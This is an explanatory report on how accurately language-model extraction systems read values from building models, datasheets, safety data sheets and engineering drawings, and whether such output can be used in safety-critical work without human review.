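# When language-model extraction can run without human review in safety-critical engineering

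## Extraction systems in engineering work and the kinds of error they make

Engineering projects keep much of their information in drawings, datasheets, manuals and model files. Somebody has to find details such as a door's fire rating or a valve's part number in these sources and type them into a calculation or database. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary language, can now do part of this work. An extraction system combines a language model with prompts, tools and checks to turn engineering sources into structured values or short answers.

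In safety-critical work, a wrong value can contribute to an injury or a major loss. In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested several extraction systems on questions about digital building models. The best was right 55 to 57 percent of the time, which they judged "insufficient for unsupervised deployment in safety-critical workflows". When, if ever, can an extraction system supply values for safety-critical engineering without a person checking them, and what must an engineer measure beforehand to know that the errors will be few enough?

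### What goes in and what comes out

A building information model (BIM) is a digital description of a building's parts, their properties and their positions. Engineers exchange these models in an open file format, Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). Software can read every property in such a file, but the properties' names and locations vary. Hellin and colleagues found door widths under Width, Rough Width, NominalWidth and, in German models, Breite. To find the width of "door 1" in one German model, a system has to recognise the door as "Tuer 001", look in a non-standard group of properties and know that Breite means width. In their system, the language model writes a short program, runs it on the building file, reads the result and writes the next program, until it has an answer or runs out of attempts.

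Drawings hold their information as symbols, lines and small text. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for reading piping and instrumentation diagrams, the schematic drawings of a process plant's equipment, pipes and instruments. In the first stage, each drawing is cut into eight image slices, and a model lists the equipment tags it can read. In the second, another copy of the model, which never sees the drawing, works out the connections from the tags, a short description of the process and a document of design rules. The second stage depends on how plants are usually built, so the model has little information that would show where a drawing departs from usual practice.

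Datasheets give a product's ratings, dimensions and materials, mostly in tables, and safety data sheets describe a chemical's hazards. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out that one table entry may carry a critical constraint, and that splitting a table can separate a value from its unit or from the conditions under which it holds. In manuals and other long documents, the same kind of figure may appear many times when only one is the right one to extract.

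Whatever the source, the user normally supplies the document, a prompt that describes the task, and a schema. The schema lists the named fields to fill, such as the set pressure of a valve, and gives each one a data type and a plain-language description. The model returns a record with those fields filled in. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a measuring instrument.

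Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, show the full extraction process for a safety data sheet on sulfuric acid. Their prompt tells the model to take each value only from the correct section of the sheet and to write "null" where the information is absent. The resulting record has separate entries for eye contact, skin contact, inhalation and so on. *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026) reports that a fixed set of fields, with null for absent values, is now standard practice in production systems. It also helps with consistency, since without it a model may write the same date in two different ways.

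Other systems return a short answer instead of a record, for instance to the question of what fire rating door D-201 has.

The values then go into other work. *Case Study* (Bailo, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) describes the Italian gas transporter Snam, which has about 11,000 regulating and metering plants on its network. Staff read the design data, equipment list and piping diagram that each plant's owner sends in, and enter the details by hand into the company's systems. The extraction system is meant to take over that reading and typing. Elsewhere, the values may go into a design calculation, a maintenance register, a compliance check or a purchase order. Once a number has been entered, it looks the same whether a person or a model read it.

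### An invented example: the relief-valve register

A relief valve opens to let out excess pressure before it ruptures a boiler or vessel. The National Board's *Pressure Relief Devices*, a guide for boiler and pressure-vessel inspectors, describes such devices as "the last line of defense for safety". The set pressure is the inlet pressure at which the valve opens in service, a definition the IADC Lexicon's *Set Pressure* entry takes from an American Petroleum Institute standard. Inspectors check that the set pressure does not exceed the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure.

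Suppose a plant owner has 1,000 relief-valve datasheets and wants a register with ten fields for each valve: tag number, service fluid, required capacity, set pressure, back pressure, relieving temperature, body material, connection size, orifice area and part number. The register and its figures are invented, but the fields follow a real specification form from the supplier Dresser Utility. The register has 10,000 values, including 1,000 set pressures. The owner will use it to plan maintenance, order replacements and check the valves against the vessels they protect.

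### Wrong, missing and invented values

A wrong value differs from the one the source gives for that field. One datasheet in the register gives a set pressure of 150 psi (about 10 bar), but the system records 150 bar. A wrong value can also be a number copied correctly from the wrong part of the source, such as a back pressure entered in the set-pressure field.

A missing value is one that the source contains but the system leaves out. For example, the datasheet gives the back pressure in a footnote, but the register shows a blank. Long lists produce many of these errors at once. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems make no mistakes on the individual pages they read but stop partway through a long table and lose all the later rows.

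An invented value fills a field that the source leaves blank. Megahed and colleagues describe a maintenance report that records an overheated motor but no cause. The correct output for the cause is "unknown", and a system that writes "cooling system failure" has invented a value, even if that cause is likely. Zhang and colleagues call this the characteristic failure on dense forms with many blanks.

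All three definitions compare the extracted value with the source, so a value copied faithfully from an out-of-date datasheet counts as correct even if it is now wrong.

Grill and colleagues measure missing and invented values separately:

- not-found rate = missing values ÷ (correct values + missing values)
- false-positive rate = invented values ÷ (invented values + fields correctly left blank)

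The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose that 900 datasheets in the invented register give a back pressure and 100 do not. The system misses 45 of the 900, reads the other 855 correctly, and fills in 20 of the 100 blanks. Its not-found rate is 5 percent and its false-positive rate is 20 percent, although it missed more than twice as many values as it invented. The formulas also don't separately count wrong values in fields that the source does fill, so anyone using such rates needs to find out how the scorers treated those errors.

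Whether an extracted value counts as an error can depend on how the field is defined. Megahed and colleagues asked four people to grade values that models had extracted from vehicle recall notices. One notice mentioned Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks but referred readers elsewhere for the list of models, and the system left the "vehicle models" field empty. Three graders marked this as incorrect and one as mostly correct. Megahed and colleagues thought the blank was defensible because Peterbilt and Kenworth are brands rather than models. Graders could disagree in the same way about "connection size" in the valve register until somebody specifies whether it means the inlet, the outlet or both.

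A silent error is one delivered with no warning. The 150 bar above is a silent error if nothing marks it as doubtful. The field holds a number, as the schema requires, so the software accepts it. Megahed and colleagues note that a record can have every field in the right format and still be wrong. Missing values can be just as silent, since a null looks the same whether the system overlooked a figure or the figure was never there.

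Instead of making a silent error, a system can abstain, which means reporting that it cannot answer and passing the question to a person. If a smudge on a scan hides one digit of a set pressure, the system can report that it cannot read the field. The wording of an abstention can mislead, however. The agent that Hellin and colleagues built abstains automatically when it runs out of attempts, and reports that the information was not found in the BIM model. A hurried reader could take that as a fact about the building, when it may only mean that the search failed.

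### How errors accumulate

Accuracy is the share of fields or questions that testers mark correct against an answer key, under a stated scoring rule. The table applies three levels of accuracy to the invented register and counts every value not marked correct as an error. The lowest, 56 percent, comes from the building-model result and is included only to give a sense of scale, since answering questions about buildings is a different task from extracting fields from a valve datasheet.

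| Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 values | Errors in 1,000 set pressures, if all fields are equally hard | Datasheets with all ten values right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 4,400 | 440 | about 3 |
| 95% | 500 | 50 | about 599 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 | about 990 |

The last column falls much faster than accuracy does because a datasheet is fully right only if all ten of its values are right. If errors are independent, so that an error in one value doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that *n* values are all right is the accuracy raised to the power *n*. Sizing a relief valve might need the fluid, required capacity, set pressure, back pressure and relieving temperature. At 56 percent accuracy, all five would be right about 5.5 percent of the time (0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055). The same problem appears at higher accuracy when a task needs more values. A compliance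 check that uses 100 fire ratings, each 99 percent likely to be right, would have all of them right about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Real errors are seldom independent. If one manufacturer prints its pressures in an unusual layout, the system may misread every datasheet from that manufacturer. At 95 percent accuracy, the 500 errors in the register could all be in 50 datasheets, leaving 950 fully correct, or they could be spread one each across 500 datasheets, leaving only 500 fully correct. If the errors were independent, 599 would be fully correct. Clustering leaves more datasheets free of errors, but it can also mean that a whole family of valves has the same mistake.

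### Four review arrangements

How many of these errors reach the finished work depends on what people check before anyone uses the values. There are four basic arrangements.

In the first, a person compares every value with its source. The register requires 10,000 comparisons, so the system saves typing but little reading.

In the second, a person checks only the values that the system or other software has flagged. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* describes how users of Textract, Amazon's document-reading service, can send a form for review when an expected field is missing or when a field has a low confidence score, the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Coverage is the share of values that the system accepts without referring them to a person. If it flags 1,500 of the 10,000 values in the register, coverage is 85 percent, and any silent errors among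 the other 8,500 are accepted.

The third arrangement is to check a sample. AWS also offers this, with reviewers auditing the model by checking a random percentage of its results. A sample is good for estimating how often the system errs, but checking it corrects only the errors in the sample. With 500 errors in the register, reviewers who checked a random sample of 500 values would find about 25 of them and leave 475 in place.

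In the fourth, nobody checks anything, and all 10,000 values go straight into use.

"Without human review" here means only this last arrangement. The other three are partial automation, even where the human part is small. But at 85 percent coverage, a procedure with a review stage still leaves 8,500 of its 10,000 values unchecked by any person, and trust in those values has to rest on something other than the reviewer.

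Most of the published advice favours partial automation. Bailo and colleagues present the Snam system as ready to support the staff who register plants. Megahed and colleagues consider extraction less useful where errors could have serious consequences and no review is planned. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the extraction vendor LlamaIndex, regard some failures as inevitable and want a person to correct them, using pointers to where each value appears in the source. LlamaIndex sells this feature. Microsoft, in the guidance for its document-reading service, suggests a human review stage for critical workflows and an accuracy "close to 100%" for sensitive records. That target is too loose for the valve register, where 99 percent accuracy would leave 100 errors and 99.9 percent would leave 10.

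## How the 55 to 57 percent figure was measured and what it shows

The 55 to 57 percent figure comes from four runs of one extraction system on the same 514 questions about buildings. The runs differed only in the extra help the system received, and they scored 55.4, 55.4, 56.0 and 56.6 percent. Hellin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built the system, assembled the questions and designed the scoring. Their score measures something different from the share of correct values in a register, so it needs explaining before an engineer can use it.

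### The questions and the buildings

The question set, ifc-bench v2, has 1,027 questions about 21 building projects, with reference answers. The projects have 37 IFC files in total, some from public collections and the rest from student coursework in Munich. They range in size from 127 recorded elements to more than 188,000. A commercial model checker found no problems in some projects and more than 4,000 in one. The group kept the faulty files on purpose because real building models rarely pass every check.

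Hellin and colleagues used 513 of the questions to develop the system and held back the other 514 for the test. According to the benchmark's dataset page, *ifc bench*, a question about fire-rated doors appeared in both halves by mistake, but a single question can change the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

The questions fall into four categories. The last two columns give the accuracy of the stronger model the group tested, first when it could run code repeatedly and then when it had one attempt.

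| Category | Example | Test questions | Repeated attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct lookup | What is the fire rating of door D-201? | 72 | 55.6% | 23.9% |
| 2. Counting and adding | How many walls are on the second floor? | 283 | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| 3. Geometric calculation | What is the total window area on the south facade? | 57 | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| 4. Incomplete information | What type of roof structure does the building have? | 102 | 57.8% | 34.3% |

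More than half of the test therefore consists of counts, totals and lists. Only 72 questions resemble the task of filling one field from one stored property.

### The run-and-retry loop

A fixed search fails on these files because a door's width can appear under four different names. IFC has a standard attribute for it, OverallWidth, but the four names are still used, and two of them can occur in the same project. A building known only as 4351 has both Width and Rough Width, and a dental clinic has both Width and NominalWidth. A program that looks for "Width" finds nothing in the German models, and in building 4351 it has two numbers to choose from. A door's rough width is normally the width of the opening that builders leave for the frame, so it is larger than the door. Using the rough width in a check of escape routes would make a doorway look wider than it is.

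The group's agent handles this by inspecting the file before answering. On each turn, the language model receives the question, the file's location, and a record of every program it has written so far with its output. It replies with more code or a final answer. The code runs in a closed environment with no network access and reads the file through IfcOpenShell, an open-source software library. When a program fails, the error message goes into the record and the model can try another approach.

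One question was about the volume of concrete in the walls of building 4351, a value the file doesn't contain. The agent took 13 turns to identify the concrete layers, calculate the volume of each wall, and multiply it by the share of the thickness that was concrete. Several of its calls to the library failed.

For comparison, the group gave the same model, GLM 4.7, a single attempt. It wrote one program, saw the output, and then had to answer or abstain. They also ran the loop with GLM 4.5 Air, a smaller and weaker model. Both models come from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The group tested each arrangement under four conditions: with no extra help, with extracts from the IfcOpenShell documentation, with tools (ready-made functions for common tasks) that people had written, and with tools that other AI agents had generated. The 95 percent confidence interval for GLM 4.7 with the loop and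 no extra help is 51.8 to 60.3 percent. The other intervals the group reported extend 3 to 5 points either side of the score.

| Extra help | GLM 4.7 with the loop | GLM 4.5 Air with the loop | GLM 4.7, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.7% | 19.1% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| Hand-written tools | 55.4% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| Generated tools | 55.4% | 23.8% | 16.9% |

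The loop added about 37 to 39 percentage points to GLM 4.7's score. The choice of model mattered about as much. With the loop, GLM 4.7 scored 26 to 40 points higher than GLM 4.5 Air. The extra help had much smaller effects. Documentation raised GLM 4.5 Air's score by about 5 points, and hand-written tools lowered it by 10 because the model kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of turns.

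Other models also do better with a loop, though not always by so much. *IFC-Copilot* (Nithyanantham, Sesterhenn and colleagues) tested two models on 100 tasks in reading, creating and editing building files. When the models could run code repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 53.2 to 86.0 percent and GPT-5.4's from 73.7 to 82.9 percent. GPT-5.4 had less room to improve because its first attempts were already better.

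### Correct answers, failures and abstentions

If nobody will check the answers, the engineer needs to know how many questions get a bad one. The last column below is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions. All three rows are for the versions with no extra help.

| Arrangement | Correct | Abstained | Answered and marked as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 with the loop | 56% | about 7% | about 37% |
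| GLM 4.7, one attempt | 19% | about 55% | about 26% |
| GLM 4.5 Air with the loop | 26% | about 20% | about 54% |

For the best of these, the percentages work out at about 288 correct answers, 35 abstentions and 191 failures.

The loop produced many more correct answers but also more failing ones. GLM 4.7 declined more than half the questions when given one attempt, but attempted nearly all of them with the loop, and the share of questions with a failing answer rose from about 26 to 37 percent. A user who checks every answer would still much prefer the loop, but one who doesn't would be left with the additional failures.

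However, 37 percent is not the rate of wrong values. An answer had to pass four criteria at once:

- faithfulness: its claims have an acceptable basis in the building file
- completeness: it includes all the relevant facts
- transparency: it states its sources or method
- relevance: it addresses the question

An answer that failed any one criterion counted as a failure. *Enabling Cross-Study Comparison* (Hellin, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026), which describes the scoring method, gives the example of a system that reports a gross floor area as "2,450 m²" and nothing more. That answer fails on transparency even if the number is right.

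The plain version of the best system attempted 479 answers, of which about 68 percent were faithful and about 82 percent were complete. Transparency and relevance were above 94 percent in all four runs, perhaps partly because the prompt described the criteria to the agent. The faithfulness rate implies that about 153 of the attempted answers lacked an acceptable basis, which is 30 percent of all the test questions. The remaining 38 or so failures were faithful but fell short in some other way, which can also matter. For example, an inspector who relied on a list of fire doors that left out two would miss those doors, even if every value in the list were correct.

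Even the 30 percent is only a rough guide to how many values are wrong, because the test of faithfulness depends on the category. In categories 1 and 2, a measurement must be within 2 percent of the reference answer and a count must match exactly. In categories 3 and 4, where several methods may be valid, the judge checks for a stated method and a plausible value. Hellin, Fuchs and colleagues describe an answer that gave the total length of a building's exterior walls as 877.47 metres, when the reference answer was 267.45 metres. The system had explained its method, and both AI judges in that study passed the answer as faithful, as did one of the two human experts.

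The dataset page puts this question in category 3 for building 4351 but in category 2 for another office building. The 2 percent limit applies in category 2. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in its own benchmark by requiring lookup answers in a fixed format that software can compare directly.

Category 4 gives credit for estimates. The answer key for the cost of the windows in building 4351 uses one price from the model and adds an estimated $350 for each window whose price the model doesn't contain. When asked about the same building's type of roof structure, the agent spent 14 turns on indirect evidence and inferred a flat reinforced concrete slab, which the answer key also gives as the probable answer. An architect might find that useful, but in the hypothetical relief-valve register, a set pressure inferred this way would be a made-up value, however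 sensible the reasoning. About 59 of the 288 correct answers were in category 4, although some of these may have only reported that the information was missing.

The scoring can also be too harsh. For a question about the type of glazing in building 4351, the correct answer in the key is that the information is not available in the BIM model. An agent that ran out of turns would report almost the same thing and still get no credit, because the accuracy formula never counts an abstention as correct. This affects at most the 35 abstentions.

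Many questions ask for several values at once, which is a bigger obstacle to working out an error rate per value. One asks for the ground-floor rooms of an office building with their areas, and the reference answer lists 18 rooms. If a system had a 97 percent chance of reading each area correctly and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only about 58 percent of the time (0.97¹⁸ ≈ 0.58). A system that scores 56 percent on such questions could therefore have a much higher accuracy per value. Hellin and colleagues don't report accuracy per value, so their result can't be converted into an expected number of errors in a register.

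### Why lookup scored below calculation

Category 1, lookup, is the closest to the work of filling a register, and the best system did poorly on it. It answered 40 of 72 questions correctly (55.6 percent), compared with 38 of 57 (66.7 percent) on geometric calculations. Most engineers would expect a higher score on lookup than on geometric calculations, and the model did show that pattern when it had one attempt.

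The group offers three reasons. First, about a quarter of the lookup questions concerned materials, which IFC files often store in several nested layers. The agent tended to stop before it reached the innermost one, and it answered 42 percent of these questions correctly. Second, many lookup questions require a complete list, so one omission makes the answer wrong, whereas most calculations end in a single number. Third, the loop helped more with calculation, where a single attempt usually ended in an abstention.

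The materials questions account for less than half of the gap. Without them, the system would score about 32 out of 53 on lookup, or 60 percent. The looser scoring of category 3 may explain some of the rest, although the group doesn't suggest this.

Chance may explain the whole 11-point difference, because with so few questions in each category the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The number of calculation questions is also uncertain, since the study reports 57 but the published test set has 50. Three other models showed the opposite pattern when Nithyanantham and colleagues tested them on the group's older question set, ifc-bench v1. The models got 70 to 82 percent of the direct questions right but only 37 to 41 percent of those that needed counting or calculation.

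The results suggest that a question can look like a simple lookup to an engineer and still be hard for the system, because the difficulty depends on how the file stores the answer. Testing an extraction system on door widths therefore reveals little about how it will do on wall materials. The results do not show that language models are better at calculating quantities than at looking them up.

### Is 55 to 57 percent a ceiling?

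Hellin and colleagues list the result among the study's limitations under the heading "Accuracy ceiling". The best evidence for a ceiling is that documentation, hand-written tools and generated tools left the stronger model within 1.2 points of its starting accuracy. An engineering firm can expect little improvement from adding a few custom functions to such a system.

The study covers only two models from one developer, and each configuration ran once. With the same loop and no extra help, accuracy rose from 25.7 percent with the weaker model to 56.0 percent with the stronger one. The results give no reason to think that 56 percent is the limit for still stronger models. The group says the benchmark leaves "substantial headroom for future methods" and calls for tests with other developers' models, including much stronger ones. "Ceiling" accurately describes only the best result among the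 systems they tested.

The group's earlier work shows how much a score depends on the questions. In *Natural Language Information Retrieval from BIM Models*, Hellin, Nousias and Borrmann (2025) reported 80 percent accuracy on 99 questions from ifc-bench v1, with each answer marked simply right or wrong. The system could use only 29 functions the group had written by hand, and faulty or missing functions caused 45 percent of its errors. The 2026 system has no such restriction, yet its score is 24 points lower. The newer test has more varied buildings, more questions that call for judgement, and stricter marking, so the drop doesn't mean the technology got worse.

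Later models have not clearly beaten the older score on the v1 questions. When Nithyanantham and colleagues checked the v1 answers by hand, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.8 percent and GPT-5 mini 65.0 percent. The tools and the markers both differed from those in the 2025 study, so small gaps between the two studies' scores mean little. The GPT-5.4 figure is also approximate, because its tally adds up to 105 answers on a set of 103 questions. All three models were good at recognising when a file lacked the information, answering 86 to 97 percent of those questions correctly. That is encouraging for unsupervised use, where an invented value may go unnoticed. The models were weak at combining several values.

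As of early December 2026, no later model appears to have a published score on the 514 test questions of ifc-bench v2. The closest work, *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Vosseler and colleagues, 2026), turned 143 of the category 4 questions into a memory test by placing the missing facts in conversations that came before the question. Grok-4.3 answered 32.4 percent of these tasks correctly with the best memory system, and 83.2 percent when it was given all the user's earlier messages. The questions and reference answers had changed, so neither score can be compared with the 57.8 percent in the category table, but the gap between them suggests that much of the difficulty with this kind of question lies in getting the missing facts to the model. On the separate BIBIMBAP tasks, which include editing, the best score was 50.2 percent.

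The building files also limit accuracy. In the May 2026 study, results ranged from 25 percent on one project to 90 percent on another. The students' building models, which they had checked and corrected for their course, gave notably better results than most others of similar size. Hellin and colleagues think consistency in the files may be the reason, though they could not test this. If they are right, a building owner could improve extraction without changing the language model, by specifying in the contract how designers must name and store each property.

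The confidence interval of 51.8 to 60.3 percent reflects chance in which questions were included in the test. Because results vary between projects, the result for a building that was not in the benchmark could lie far outside this interval. A firm that wants to know how well the system will do on its own buildings has to test it on them.

The group judged its best result "insufficient" for unsupervised safety-critical work but did not say what accuracy would be sufficient. More than a third of the questions received a failing answer, so the group hardly needed to set a threshold. A system that got 97 percent right would be harder to judge. Three errors in a hundred might be tolerable in the part numbers on an order that a supplier will check, but far too many in the set pressures of relief valves.

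## Accuracy on other engineering documents

Tests on other engineering sources have produced scores well above and well below the 55 to 57 percent for building models. The highest scores come from small, clearly defined tasks. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) scored how faithfully several models reported single specifications, such as supply voltage, from a pressure sensor's datasheet, and the scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. In *LLM-ADAM* (2026), three models read 18 settings from each of 20 files of 3D-printer instructions, and each model got more than 90 percent of the settings right to within an engineering tolerance.

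Models score lower when the source is large or crowded. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 377 questions about 107 complete engineering drawings, and the best model answered 53 percent correctly. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) had four models list the parts shown in 494 diagrams from US military repair manuals. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a model that read a controller's 6,979-page PDF and got 36 percent of the equations exactly right. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI, 2026), which is unrelated to the LlamaIndex benchmark of the same name, had six leading models fill a 369-field record from company financial reports, and none produced a usable one.

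| Source | Models | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-sensor datasheet (*Fidelity Is Not Enough*) | Several, including GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | Faithfulness of single specifications | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| 3D-printer files (*LLM-ADAM*) | Three, including GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Number within a set tolerance | Above 90% |
| Business documents (Zhang and colleagues) | 14 systems, mid-2026 | Exact value, after tidying formats | 47.9 to 95.6% |
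| Safety data sheets (Grill and colleagues) | Four, 2024 to early 2025 | Field matches the answer key | 66 to 84% |
| Parts diagrams (Kumar and colleagues) | Four, late 2025 to 2026 | Item number listed; words shared with the description | 0.61 to 0.87; 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Piping and instrumentation diagrams (Zhu and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | Equipment tag found; connection found | 78 to 100%; 38 to 81% |
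| Large drawings (Li and colleagues) | 11, up to GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | All essential content right | 13 to 53% |
| Building models, reading tasks only (Kujat and colleagues) | Six, 2025 to early 2026 | Answer matches in a fixed format | 9 to 47% |
| Control-logic PDF (*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*) | Qwen 3.5 (2026) | Equation exactly right | 36% |
| Financial reports, 369 fields (Ferguson and colleagues) | Six, late 2025 | Record in a valid format | 0 of 42 attempts |

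### What the scores count

The rows can't be ranked because their scores measure different things. The parts diagrams have two results that seem to contradict each other. In these diagrams, numbers with leader lines point to the parts of an assembly, and a table elsewhere in the manual describes each part. The higher result, 0.61 to 0.87, is the share of that table's item numbers that the model listed. A model that writes "14" gets credit for item 14 even if it describes the part incorrectly.

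The lower result, 0.03 to 0.18, comes from comparing the model's descriptions with the manual's word by word, which marks down correct answers. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote "self-locking nut" where the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". Their rule splits text at spaces and leaves commas attached, so the two descriptions have no words in common and the correct answer scores zero. A second measure, which compares meaning instead of words, gave 0.14 to 0.36.

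That is still low, and a more basic reason is that the models saw the diagram without its parts table. They had to work out from its shape that item 14 was a self-locking nut. The prompt also required a part number and a quantity for every item, with no instructions for cases where the diagram didn't show them. When a quantity was hard to see, models tended to write "1". The scorers didn't grade either field. The study is therefore good evidence that models can find the numbered items on a crowded diagram, but a maintenance planner can't use it to estimate how often they would copy a part number correctly from a table.

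Other scoring rules give wrong answers too much credit. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) asked 19 questions about one piping and instrumentation diagram. An AI judge scored each answer for correctness, completeness, relatedness and coherence, and the reported accuracy is the average of the four. One question asked for the set pressure of a safety valve, which was 6.0 bar. Claude Haiku 3.5, given the diagram as an image, answered with a different pressure. The judge gave this answer 0.2 for correctness but 0.6 for relatedness because it was about the set pressure, even though it would be a wrong value in a valve register.

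### Safety data sheets and the 90 percent threshold

The safety data sheet study is the closest of these to filling in a register, because it scored 235 named fields across ten sheets. Grill and colleagues tried 21 combinations of model, prompt and input format. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt to reason step by step, was right on 84 percent of fields, missed 14 percent of the values that were present, and filled in 11 percent of the fields that should have stayed blank. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 66 percent of fields and wrongly filled in 28 percent of those that should have stayed blank.

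All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores show what was possible then. The evidence is also thinner than it first appears, because the ten sheets have 235 fields each, or 2,350 in total. The abstract's figure of more than 50,000 extracted fields must count the same fields again for each of the 21 combinations, since 2,350 times 21 is 49,350.

Grill and colleagues also write in the abstract that no model reached the 90 percent accuracy "commonly required for reliable real-world deployment". Later in the paper, they describe 90 percent as the level required for autonomous use in industrial safety. They cite no standard, regulation or survey for either statement, so an engineer shouldn't treat the number as an established threshold.

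An accuracy threshold of 90 percent would be a poor choice for safety work. At that rate, a data sheet with 235 fields would contain about 23 errors. The hypothetical valve register would contain 1,000, with about 100 of them in set pressures if all fields were equally hard to extract. But 90 percent might be good enough for a searchable index of data sheets, where users open the original before acting on it.

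### Long lists and large records

On business documents, the biggest losses in accuracy came with longer documents. In the July 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent on documents of up to ten pages, 69.8 percent on 11 to 50 pages, and 27.9 percent on longer ones. Gemini and the other systems mostly failed by leaving out whole records rather than misreading them. On tables with more than a thousand rows, all six models that had to answer in a single pass scored below 10 percent.

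Systems that could return to the document did much better on those tables. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, an agent that can write and run programs, scored 87.8 percent, and LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored 95.9 percent. LlamaExtract also came first overall, with 95.6 percent. LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract and ran the benchmark, but it has published the data and scoring code, so a buyer can check the ranking. Two competing products also scored above 87 percent on the largest tables, so the advantage of returning to the document isn't limited to LlamaIndex's product.

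A long document is not necessarily hard to extract from if there are few fields to fill. Ferguson and colleagues included loan agreements that averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields. The four GPT and Gemini models got 81 to 87 percent of those fields right. They got only 0 to 48 percent right on research papers, which averaged 42 pages but required lists of references that could exceed a hundred entries. The two Claude models scored zero on the loan agreements because their provider didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

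Of the 210 attempts in that benchmark, 103 produced no valid record. In 41 the model returned nothing usable, in 31 stray commas broke the format, and in 20 the provider rejected the file for its length. Ordinary software can detect all of these failures and send the document to a person. It would miss an otherwise well-formed list that stops at row 400, which makes that failure more dangerous when no one reviews the output.

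When Ferguson and colleagues used the providers' setting that forces output to follow the schema, the share of valid records fell from 51 to 37 percent, largely because the providers rejected the more complicated schemas. Splitting the work into smaller tasks looks like a safer way to reduce formatting errors. For the invented valve register, the system could read one datasheet at a time and return ten fields, instead of producing a single table of 1,000 valves.

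### Images, text and original files

Most models in these tests read text more accurately than pictures of text. In the safety data sheet study, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 82 percent when software had first converted the PDF to text, and 73 percent when the model read the PDF directly. The gap was four points for GPT-4o and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have a similar weakness with graphs. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro extracted data from 30 materials-science papers with 94.7 percent accuracy overall, but 83.5 percent where it had to read values off graphs. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives a range from the high 80s to the mid 90s for leading systems, which puts Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy at the upper end.

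Converting documents to text also loses information. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) checked a small model's readings of physics papers against an expert's and found that conversion had destroyed 6.7 percent of the parameters in the PDFs. A model that receives only the converted text cannot recover them. The paper also lists another silent error, in which the model enters 0.0 or 1.0 for a parameter that the source doesn't state. In a valve register, a back pressure of 0.0 would look normal for a valve that discharges to the open air.

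Models may extract information more accurately from the data file behind a document than from the document itself. Alimin and Schweidtmann gave models the same piping diagram in several forms. With partial credit for wrong values, the average score was 0.66 for the image, 0.80 for the data file from the design software, and 0.84 for a simplified network of equipment and connections derived from that file. The scores come from a single diagram, but the ordering makes sense because the data file records which pipe joins which vessel, while a model given the image has to trace the line.

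The power-plant team's PDF was a printout from the control software. About 65 percent of its pages weren't diagrams, and the model reported components on them that didn't exist. Some printed labels didn't match the names the software used internally, and reading page by page lost every connection that continued on another page. Only about half of the connections the model reported were right. On a 100-page sample, it had reproduced 75 percent of the equations exactly, so anyone relying on the sample would have expected twice the accuracy that the full document gave.

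*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* recommends finding out which program produced a document, and whether that program can export the data, before choosing a model. For the invented register, if the valve supplier keeps its specifications in a database, exporting them would avoid most of the errors from reading 1,000 PDFs.

### Connections and calculations

Models find labels on a drawing more reliably than they work out how the labelled items relate. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their methods ten times on two piping and instrumentation diagrams, one of a nitrogen plant and one of a flue gas cleaning plant. The figures below are averages over those runs.

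When Gemini 3 Pro extracted everything in one step, it found 86 percent of the equipment tags on the first drawing and 78 percent on the second, but only 56 and 59 percent of the connections. When it only had to list tags, its tag scores rose to 100 percent on both drawings. A second copy of the model then worked out the connections without seeing the drawing. It got 50 and 38 percent of them right from the tag list alone, and 81 and 74 percent when it also had a process description and design rules.

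The improvement of 30 points or more therefore came from design knowledge rather than from the drawings. Both drawings were conventional, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the system would find an unusual connection, which is often what safety reviewers are looking for.

Even the best reconstructions needed an average of 24 corrections on the first drawing and 48 on the second. The first drawing, of a nitrogen plant, has 53 connections, and the model got 81 percent of them right, so missing or wrong connections account for only about 10 of the 24 corrections. Most of the others were probably for connections that the model had added, which the percentage scores don't penalise.

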